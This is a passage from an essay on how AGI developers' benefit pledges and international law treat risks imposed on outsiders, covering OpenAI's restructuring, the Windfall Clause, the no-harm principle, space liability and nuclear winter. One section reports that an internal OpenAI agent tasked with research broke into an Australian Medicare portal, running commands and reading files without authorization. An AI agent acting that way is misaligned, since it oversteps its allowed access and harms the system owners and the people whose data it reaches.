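In its filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI called for benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" (Fortune, 2026). In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI still talks about spreading benefits as widely as possible, but its current mission does not mention distributing them evenly. An AGI that made its owners trillions of dollars and gave the farmer a slightly better weather forecast would benefit them all, but the shares would hardly be fair.

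In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. A trustee normally has a named beneficiary, a known sum and a court to answer to, whereas the Charter specifies no sum, no event that would trigger a payment and nobody who could demand one. OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles is vaguer. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, it replaces many of the company's own commitments with suggestions for the whole industry.

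The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which OpenAI set up to advise on its charitable work, warned that "all" too often ends up meaning "some". The institutions it said it consulted represent over 7 million Americans.

### The profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI (2019) made a more definite promise when it created a company to raise money from investors. Each investor could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit owned everything above that. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors, but it negotiated each limit separately and warned that it might change the structure.

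A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites press reports, unconfirmed by OpenAI at the time, that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would exceed 600 times within ten years.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the profit cap with ordinary shares. In return for its claim on profits above the cap, the nonprofit received a 26 percent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cites earlier reports of a stake worth about $37.5 billion. Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

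Whether the public gained from this change depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with their returns capped at 100 times that amount, or $1 trillion. If the company paid out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion with a 26 percent stake. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion with the stake. The nonprofit would get the same amount under either arrangement if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion.

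The Foundation will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap. Even so, the public probably gave up the most in the case where AGI makes its owners extraordinarily rich, which is also when the people who bear the risk of AGI have the strongest claim to a share.

### Who can hold the foundation to its mission

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to Delaware News (2025), it dropped the idea after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) leaves the nonprofit in charge of choosing the company's board and requires the company to report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute.

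The agreement does not specify how much the Foundation must give away or when. Its only parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, who acts for the people of California, so the farmer has no role in enforcing it. The Foundation's mission covers all of humanity, so it may spend money in Bolivia, but the agreement does not require it to.

In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced that the OpenAI Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's dangers. He gave no time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes, but in March 2026 the Foundation promised to grant $1 billion over the following year. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 and ended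 the year with holdings worth about $167 billion. Divided among everyone alive, the 2025 grants come to half a cent each, the promised $1 billion to 12.5 cents, and the whole $167 billion to a single payment of about $21.

However, equal shares are a poor measure of what a charity can do. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation plans to support Alzheimer's research and public health data. A treatment for Alzheimer's would be worth far more than 12.5 cents to a patient who could get it.

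The Foundation also has a conflict of interest. Its safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, so a long delay could shrink its endowment. The California agreement addresses this by requiring the company's directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. The farmer needs the Foundation to oversee the company more than he needs a grant. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that it had any staff dedicated to oversight.

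### The Windfall Clause

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Signing would be voluntary, but a company that signed would have to pay. The amount depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. These are the rates they used as an illustration:

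| Profits as a share of world product | Share of profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its band. A company whose profits equaled 2 percent of world product would owe 1 percent on the second band and 20 percent on the part above 1 percent of world product, or about a tenth of its profits in total. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 percent rate.

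Under the sample payment schedule in "The Windfall Clause," by O'Keefe and colleagues, a company that earned $1 trillion a year when world product was $120 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion of profit and 1 percent on the remaining $880 billion. That makes $8.8 billion, or $1.10 for each of 8 billion people. In the paper's larger example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. If the world then has 10 billion people, each would get about $49.

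The number of successful companies matters even more. With world product at $120 trillion, a single company earning $10 trillion would owe about $1.77 trillion, or $221 per person. Ten companies earning $1 trillion each would owe $88 billion altogether, or $11 per person, although the total profit is the same. If the ten companies competed by cutting prices, they would earn and owe less, but their customers would gain.

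In an earlier paper on the clause, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) give a reason for it that resembles Fletcher's concern with one-sided risk. If a few companies kept all the profits, they write, "humanity at large will have borne the risk" without sharing the reward. Yet the clause pays only after a huge success, while the risk begins much earlier and may come from companies that never earn a windfall. They estimate that signing would cost a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 about $649 million in present value. This low cost makes it easier for directors to justify signing, but it also means that the promise was worth about 8 cents to each person alive.

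*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies that have all promised to give away part of a windfall, which leaves them less to compete for. They could then have less reason to hurry, which would make the farmer safer even if he never received a payment.

In the online discussion *FHI Report*, a former equity analyst objected that the clause would discourage useful investment. A project that earns 20 percent before tax would earn 5 percent after a 25 percent corporate tax and a 50 percent windfall payment. The 50 percent rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world product, so this is an extreme case, but O'Keefe agreed that some investment would disappear. He also accepted that the clause does not charge companies for the harm they do. He compared it to a gas tax that pays for roads, because fuel use roughly tracks road wear and he expected enormous AI profits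 to come with serious dangers. He wrote that a tax on the dangers themselves would be better.

### Founders' pledges and national dividends

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that all of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge does not cover what other shareholders earn, and the founders can choose which causes to support. If they owned a tenth of a company worth $2 trillion, they would give away $160 billion, or $20 for each person alive.

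A government can legally require every company in the country to share the benefits, including companies that would never sign a Windfall Clause. According to index.vn, OpenAI's 2026 principles recommend that governments consider new economic structures. One possibility is a public wealth fund, which would own shares in AI companies and pay residents a dividend. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents dividends from a fund built on oil money.

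But Alaska pays only Alaskans. If the United States collected 10 percent of a $1 trillion profit and divided it equally among its roughly 340 million residents, each would get about $294 and the farmer in Bolivia would get nothing. Money from O'Keefe and colleagues' clause could go to people in any country, which they consider a main advantage over most taxes.

| Pledge or proposal | Who is bound | Who can enforce it | What triggers payment | People in other countries |
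|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | Nobody named | Nothing specified | Included, with no stated share |
| OpenAI's profit cap, until 2025 | Investors and employees | The nonprofit | Returns above each investor's limit | Only if the nonprofit spends money there |
| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation and OpenAI | State attorneys general, but no payout is set | The Foundation's decisions on grants | Eligible, with no guaranteed share |
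| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | The body that distributes the money | Profits above 0.1% of world product | Included by design |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | The founders personally | Probably nobody before they transfer the money | The founders' own decisions | Eligible, with no guaranteed share |
| Public wealth fund | Companies that the law covers | The government | Whatever the law sets | Usually left out |

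### What $12.50 a year would pay for

Suppose a company made a profit of $1 trillion a year and divided 10 percent of it equally among the world's 8 billion people. Each person would get $12.50 a year, which is about four days' income for someone who lives on $3 a day. The total of $100 billion is more than ten times what the Windfall Clause would require from the same profit. If the company paid only the poorest 800 million people, each would get $125 a year.

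A payment of $12.50 a year is very little compensation for a deadly risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, it would compensate for an annual chance of death of about 1.25 in a million. Over 40 years, the farmer would receive $500, which would compensate for a 1 percent chance of death only if he valued his life at $50,000 or less.

Better medicine could be worth much more to him than the dividend. If he has 40 years left, a treatment that gave him one extra year would outweigh a 1 percent chance of immediate death. If he would pay $1,000 for that year, the treatment would be worth as much to him as 80 years of dividends. Cheaper services could also match the dividend. If he spends $300 a year on phone service, transport and medicines, and AI lowers their prices by 5 percent, he saves $15 a year.

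The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told WTOP News that people tend to look at where OpenAI's money goes, but that whether its product serves humanity is equally important.

However, the farmer may wait a long time for new medicine. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996 at about $10,000 a year. Most African patients went without it until cheap generics arrived in the following decade, and many died before then. A developer that wanted to justify the risk to the farmer could do more for him by guaranteeing affordable drugs than by giving him a tenth of its profits. Taylor promises health data that any scientist can use, but none of the pledges guarantees anyone a treatment.

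### Benefits that nobody asked for

The farmer never asked for the benefits, even if they do reach him. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines neighbors who set up a public address system and assign every resident a day to run it. He thinks a resident who has enjoyed the music and stories still need not give up a day, because people cannot hand someone a benefit and then demand something in return. In exchange for cheap medicine, AI developers would impose a chance of death on the farmer, which is a greater burden than a day's work and one he had no way to refuse.

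Defenders of AGI can reply that Nozick's rule would forbid most public goods. Governments pay for vaccine research without asking each citizen, and nearly everyone is better off as a result. But this research mainly costs the public money. Volunteers agree to take the untested vaccine, and most adults can refuse the approved one.

The oral polio vaccine is a better example for the defenders. It contains a weakened live virus that can spread from a vaccinated child to other people, and in rare cases it paralyzes someone who never agreed to take it. Health authorities used it anyway, because polio was paralyzing hundreds of thousands of children a year. Few people would say they acted wrongly, so a benefit can sometimes justify a risk even when the people affected agreed to neither.

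The case for the vaccine was unusually strong, and AGI developers can offer the farmer none of the assurances that supported it. The vaccine protected the same communities it endangered, and health workers gave it to poor children as well as rich ones. Doctors could compare the cases of paralysis it caused with the cases it prevented. Once polio was rare enough, a country could switch to an injected vaccine with no live virus, as the United States did in 2000.

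Experiments that make viruses more dangerous to study them are closer to AGI development. Their supporters hope the results will help prevent pandemics, but an escaped virus could kill people who had never heard of the laboratory. In 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS. It resumed in 2017 after writing rules for reviewing them. Everyone might have benefited from the experiments, but officials still wanted someone outside the laboratory to judge whether each one was worth the risk.

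## Risk that crosses borders and the duty not to harm other states

The officials who reviewed the virus experiments worked for the US government, although an escaped virus could have killed people in any country. Similarly, most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. If frontier AI caused a catastrophe that killed everyone, about four-fifths of the victims would be people living in other countries.

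A government that considers only its own citizens will take too little care. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. It saves an expected 8,000 lives, about 340 of them American. At $10 million a life, the measure is worth $80 billion to the world and $3.4 billion to the United States, so a government that counted only American lives would reject it. The no-harm principle in international law is meant to correct this by requiring each state to take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states.

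### Fumes, mines and pulp mills

The principle goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes drifted into Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures a neighboring country by fumes. The injury had to be serious, and the evidence for it had to be "clear and convincing". The tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter.

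The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, adopted a broader rule that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized mills on the river between them. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. It found that Uruguay had broken a river treaty by failing to notify Argentina and negotiate before approving the mills. But it also found that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution, so Argentina received no compensation and the one mill in operation kept running.

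### A small chance of a disaster

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contain the most detailed rules for harm that has not yet happened. The Commission is a group of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law.

Its definition of risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm" as well as a high probability of lesser but still significant harm. Lawyers applying it have to consider the probability and size of the harm together. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, more than twice the official toll at Bhopal. If AGI development carries even that much risk, it plausibly meets the definition.

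The Commission also recognized something like Fletcher's background risk. States affect one another through lawful activities at home, and it considered these "mutual impacts" tolerable below the level of significant harm. Above that level, it did not excuse a state from its duty because the other state posed an equal danger. Two countries with equally hazardous chemical plants on their shared border would each owe the other the full duty of prevention, whereas Fletcher would call the risks reciprocal. The no-harm principle therefore applies between the United States and China as well as between either of them and Bolivia.

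Whether an activity is risky depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, even if the people in charge underestimated the danger. This is close to Steigleder's view of the man with the pistol. A safe activity can also become risky later. The Commission gives the example of a sound reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. An AI model that gains new abilities during training could be another example.

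### What a careful government has to do

The duty to prevent harm is a duty of due diligence, so a state that takes proper care has met it even if an accident happens. This makes the duty closer to negligence than to strict liability. The required care increases with the danger, and the International Law Commission expects much stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement for activities that could cause a disaster.

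When a private company runs the dangerous activity, the government does not have to take part in it, but it must regulate the company. Under the draft articles, it has to:

1. require the company to get permission, even if the activity is already under way, and again before any major change
2. base its decision on an assessment of the harm that the activity could do abroad
3. notify the states likely to suffer that harm, send them the assessment and wait up to six months for their replies
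4. consult them about precautions if they ask.

The other states have no veto. If the talks fail, the government may let the activity go ahead, provided that it takes their interests into account. This avoids Hansson's society of stalemates, but Hansson would dislike the way the Commission balances interests, because it lets a government weigh the advantages for its own country against the potential harm to another. For AGI, this could mean counting economic growth in the United States as a reason to impose risk on people in Bolivia.

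A government cannot defend itself by saying that its own laws gave it no power to act. Britain tried a similar defense after the American Civil War, when the United States complained that British shipyards had supplied the Confederacy with warships such as the *Alabama*. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The arbitrators objected that a state must change inadequate laws. In 1986, after an accident at the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, Switzerland admitted that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough. A government that relied entirely on AI companies' voluntary promises would be open to the same criticism.

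### The climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on what states must do about climate change. It applied the duty to prevent harm to the whole climate system, rejecting some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage across a border, like the fumes from Trail. A state has this duty even if many others also pollute and nobody can calculate its exact share of the damage. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since developers in several countries may contribute to the danger by racing one another.

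The Court also held that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. If the same were true of AI, Bolivia could complain without showing that it was in more danger than other countries.

Climate change is a more reciprocal risk than AGI. The Court emphasized that all states contribute to it, though to very different degrees, and that all suffer from it. Bolivia emits carbon dioxide but trains no frontier models, which gives it a stronger complaint about AI than about the climate. But the evidence that AI could cause extinction is much weaker than the evidence for climate change. The Court demanded a "stringent" standard of care partly because science had "indisputably established" the danger of climate change, and science has not done so for extinction from AI.

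### Satellites, houses and other satellites

Space law treats one-sided risks differently from shared ones, much as Fletcher did with airplanes. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The state is liable for damage to another country's satellite only if it was at fault, as Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention* explains. Satellites endanger one another, but people on the ground or in aircraft do not endanger satellites.

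LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* lists the people the treaty excludes, including foreigners who help operate the satellite and guests invited to the launch. Both groups have chosen to be near the danger. The treaty also excludes the launching state's own citizens, because it deals only with claims between states. Reciprocity cannot explain this exclusion, since a Russian farmer hit by a Soviet satellite would have been as innocent as a Canadian farmer.

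On January 24, 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, broke up over Canada. Radioactive debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada wrote in its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), that some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada that the satellite was coming down. Canada searched for the debris until October and then asked the Soviet Union to pay part of the cost.

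| Stage of the search, 1978 | Cost to Canada | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| January 24 to April 20 | C$12.05 million | C$4.41 million |
| April 21 to October 15 | C$1.92 million | C$1.63 million |
| Total | C$13.97 million | C$6.04 million |

Canada left interest out of its claim, along with wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway, according to *After the Fall*, an article in the *McGill Law Journal*. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly admitting liability. That was half of the claim and just over a fifth of the cost of the search.

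The same rule applied even though Canada had satellites of its own. Liability under the treaty depends on where the damage occurs, so there is no need to compare everything each state does to endanger the other. This avoids Hurd's problem of comparing risks as different as those from ocelots and boomerangs. A treaty on AI could work similarly, with absolute liability for harm to outsiders and fault liability between developers. Its drafters would have to decide whether an AI company like Hugging Face counts as an outsider.

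Canada also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle for all very dangerous activities. If so, the principle might cover AGI without a new treaty. But this was one side's argument in a case that never reached a court. The International Court of Justice considered a related idea in its climate opinion, that polluters must pay for the damage they cause. It observed that states have not accepted this idea as binding between them unless a treaty says so.

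### A duty to regulate AI

No AI treaty resembles the Space Liability Convention, but some scholars think states already have a duty to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Scientists disagree about the probability of extinction but generally accept that it is above zero. Like Klotz, Druzin and colleagues respond to this uncertainty with the precautionary principle. They consider it a general principle of international law, which would bind states even if they had not signed an AI treaty. They combine it with the human right to life, which requires governments to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

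A probability above zero is too weak a test, because almost any activity would meet it, even Häggström's taxi maneuver with a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of disaster. Druzin and colleagues admit that lawyers still argue about what the precautionary principle requires. The right to life may not help the farmer in Bolivia, since the United States has long maintained that its duties under the main treaty on civil and political rights end at its borders.

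The no-harm principle is a safer basis for their conclusion. It is a duty that states owe to other states, so it clearly applies across borders, and what it requires depends on how large the expected harm is. The International Court of Justice already includes precautionary measures, where necessary, in due diligence. A lawyer for Bolivia could rely on that without proving that precaution is a separate principle that binds every state.

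*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers what should happen after AI causes harm abroad. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model that Meta has published, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient may be able to sue the local company, but the law is unsettled on whether Meta owes anything. Tran expects more such cases because companies in different countries supply the data, models and products.

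Tran looks for remedies in schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and pollution. Some of these schemes use strict liability, pay victims from a common fund, or make one party responsible for the whole accident so that victims know whom to sue. Tran doubts that taxpayers should support such a fund for AI as they do for vaccines, since AI does not always provide a comparable public good. Tran does not propose a particular institution, because states competing over AI have little reason to accept binding rules.

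A common fund could compensate victims after an accident, but the International Law Commission preferred prevention because money often cannot restore what the accident destroyed.

### If Bolivia complained

Suppose Bolivia objected to a private company's training run in California. Blaming the company would be a weak defense for the US government, because Bolivia would be complaining about the government's own failure to regulate it. Responsibility would be harder to assign if an American company trained the model in another country and someone in a third country modified it. Each state with jurisdiction over part of the work would have to take care, but after an accident a court would still have to decide how much each had contributed to it.

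Bolivia would also need evidence of the danger. It could cite Amodei's 25 percent estimate and the surveys of AI researchers, and the United States could cite LeCun. The disagreement would not defeat Bolivia's whole case, because a state must try to find out which activities on its territory are dangerous. If the US government had never assessed the training run, it could hardly excuse itself by citing a lack of evidence. This argument supports a duty to investigate and share the results, but not necessarily a duty to stop the run.

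A more technical objection is that the draft articles may not cover software. They apply only to activities that threaten other countries through their "physical consequences". The Commission added this limit mainly to exclude economic policies, such as a change in interest rates, but it also required the harm to result from some physical quality of the activity. A weapons store qualifies because it might explode by accident, not because an army might use the weapons.

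If an AI model designed a virus that killed people in Bolivia, the deaths would be physical, but the danger would come from the model's abilities, not from the data center's heat or electricity. A court could therefore read the limit either way. The Court's later cases on prevention are also hard to apply because they concern environmental damage. *Corfu Channel* fits AI better because it protects the rights of states in general, though it covers only what a government knowingly allows. After years of public warnings from AI leaders, a government would struggle to claim that it did not know about the risk.

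Even with a good case, Bolivia might not find a court to hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states accept its authority, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. The draft articles never became a treaty. Pemmaraju, who had been in charge of the Commission's work on them, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the General Assembly merely "took note" of them.

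Bolivia could instead persuade the General Assembly to ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, as the Assembly did on climate change. The United States could vote against the request but not veto it. The opinion would not be binding, although Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* says the climate opinion carries considerable political and moral weight. An opinion on AI could be useful before a catastrophe by establishing whether governments must assess frontier AI and warn other countries about it.

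### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In a smaller cross-border case in June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then found that it could send commands to the Medicare server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence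 that the agent had reached patients' records.

The table uses Australian time. In San Francisco it was still June 18 when the agent broke in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email |
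| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| October 6 | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
| November 23 | The government releases its emails and text messages about the breach |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach before it told Australia, and the news then took nine days to reach Prime Minister Albanese's office. Services Australia had rated the incident as low impact. Albanese complained that there had been no notification "at all" before September 10, but he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intruder.

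The risk was one-sided, since Services Australia did nothing to endanger OpenAI. However, the breach probably falls outside the no-harm principle. The Commission requires a real detrimental effect, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent also caused no physical damage. If it had deleted health records and patients had died for lack of them, the harm would have been serious and Australia would have faced the dispute over physical consequences.

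The delay is more troubling than the damage. Under the draft articles, a government warns other countries before it permits a dangerous activity. Australia instead heard from OpenAI twelve weeks after the event, and only because the company had reviewed its old tests following the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

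Sam Altman declined to attend, so Kwon flew to Sydney and apologized, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and had treated the breach as a technical matter between security teams. He said OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even with incomplete information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had recently told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon also supported a law that would make such disclosures compulsory.

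The government was considering compulsory reporting and whether the hack had broken Australian law. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Because OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, such a law could give the country the warning that international law has not. Bolivia could pass the same law, but a company might find it easier to leave such a small market than to comply.

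## Nuclear winter and the countries outside the arms race

Bolivia has no nuclear weapons, so it cannot threaten the countries that do. Nine countries have them, and the United States and Russia hold nearly 90 percent of the warheads, according to The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears*. These nine countries rely on deterrence, threatening nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack. If deterrence failed, smoke from their burning cities could ruin harvests in countries outside the war. Nuclear deterrence is therefore the closest existing case of a few states endangering everyone else.

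### From burning cities to failed harvests

In the early 1980s, scientists began to warn that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes the chain of events.

1. The heat of each explosion sets fire to anything that will burn, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires.
2. If there is enough fuel, the fires merge into a firestorm, and a column of hot air carries soot upward.
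3. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes soot within days or weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.
4. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools and rainfall changes.
5. Crops fail, and people go hungry far from the war.

Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can lift the soot into the stratosphere. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) calculates that the soot would take 8.7 years to fall to about 37 percent of its original amount. At that rate, half would remain after six years. The paper also predicts that populated areas would lose 20 to 50 percent of the ozone above them, which would let in more ultraviolet light.

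Wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere in much this way. The smoke contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, though, and even the smallest war that Mills and colleagues modeled would produce 250 times as much. The wildfires are good evidence that soot can rise, but not that a war would produce millions of tonnes of it.

### Who would starve

In 2022, climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people would starve after six nuclear wars of different sizes. They combined a climate model with models of fisheries and four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat). In the smallest war, farmland cooled by up to 1.5°C and the crops yielded 7 percent fewer calories. In the largest, farmland cooled by up to 14.8°C and yields fell by about 90 percent.

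| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
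| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| United States, its allies, Russia and China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

Most of the victims of the largest war would be from outside the countries under attack. Those seven countries had about 2.1 billion people in 2010, the year of the population figures Xia and colleagues used. Even if all of them starved, about 3.2 billion of the dead would be from other countries.

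A war between India and Pakistan could cause worse food shortages abroad than at home, because the cooling is greatest far to the north. In the largest scenario, India's food supply falls by 18 percent, China's by 82 percent and Russia's by 89 percent. These figures include only the effects of soot, not the destruction of India's roads, ports and farms.

The death tolls also depend on what survivors do. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, eat their stores in the first year and give people half of the grain they now feed to animals. They also assume that each country then keeps as many people alive as it can and gives the rest nothing. Halting trade would leave about 5 percent of the world's people, or 350 million, short of food even without a war. If people instead shared all food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now grown for animals, everyone could survive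 the largest war between India and Pakistan, but even equal sharing would not feed everyone after the largest war in the table.

Xia and colleagues leave out measures that would ease the famine, such as switching to hardier crops and emergency foods like seaweed. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, which would make it worse.

### How much soot would rise

Researchers largely agree that millions of tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there.

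*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulation, run at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The researchers modeled the fireball and the spreading fire to estimate how much soot would rise. The simulated cooling was slight, brief and mostly limited to the Arctic. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement between Reisner's group and Mills and colleagues to how each group treated the soot and what kind of fire it expected.

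Xia's coauthor Alan Robock and his colleagues objected that Los Alamos had simulated a fire in suburban Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. The Los Alamos team defended its work in *Reply to comment by Robock et al* (2019).

Both groups could be right, each about a different kind of fire. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a 2020 study from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, modeled individual smoke plumes. According to ZME Science, it found that fires in dense cities would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while suburban fires would have little or no effect.

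Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists tend to divide by employer: university researchers usually find severe cooling, while weapons laboratories, which benefit from military spending, stress the uncertainties. In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of nuclear winter, and the physicist Edward Teller called him a "propagandizer". A scientist's employer is a reason to check a fire model but does not show that the model is wrong. The Livermore study also fits the pattern poorly, since a weapons laboratory found that dense fires could cause substantial cooling.

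The US Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence. Their committee did no modeling of its own and did not settle the dispute. It found the most uncertainty about how cities burn and how societies would react, and found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the harvest. It also thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's.

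This uncertainty is not very reassuring for people outside the war. If there were only a 20 percent chance that Xia and colleagues were right about the largest war, and nobody starved otherwise, the expected number of famine deaths would still be over a billion.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to commission its own study. Ireland and New Zealand introduced the proposal on behalf of a coalition of 48 countries, according to the Program on Science and Global Security's *Sébastien Philippe at the United Nations* (2025). UNA-UK reports that 144 countries voted in favor, including China, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel of 21 scientists is due to report in 2027. It consulted governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026).

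### Rivals, allies and bystanders

The United States and Russia impose roughly reciprocal risks on each other, like two pilots in the same airspace. Bolivia is like someone in a house below, exposed to a risk from the pilots without imposing a comparable one on them. That would be true even if soot from a nuclear war also ruined American and Russian harvests.

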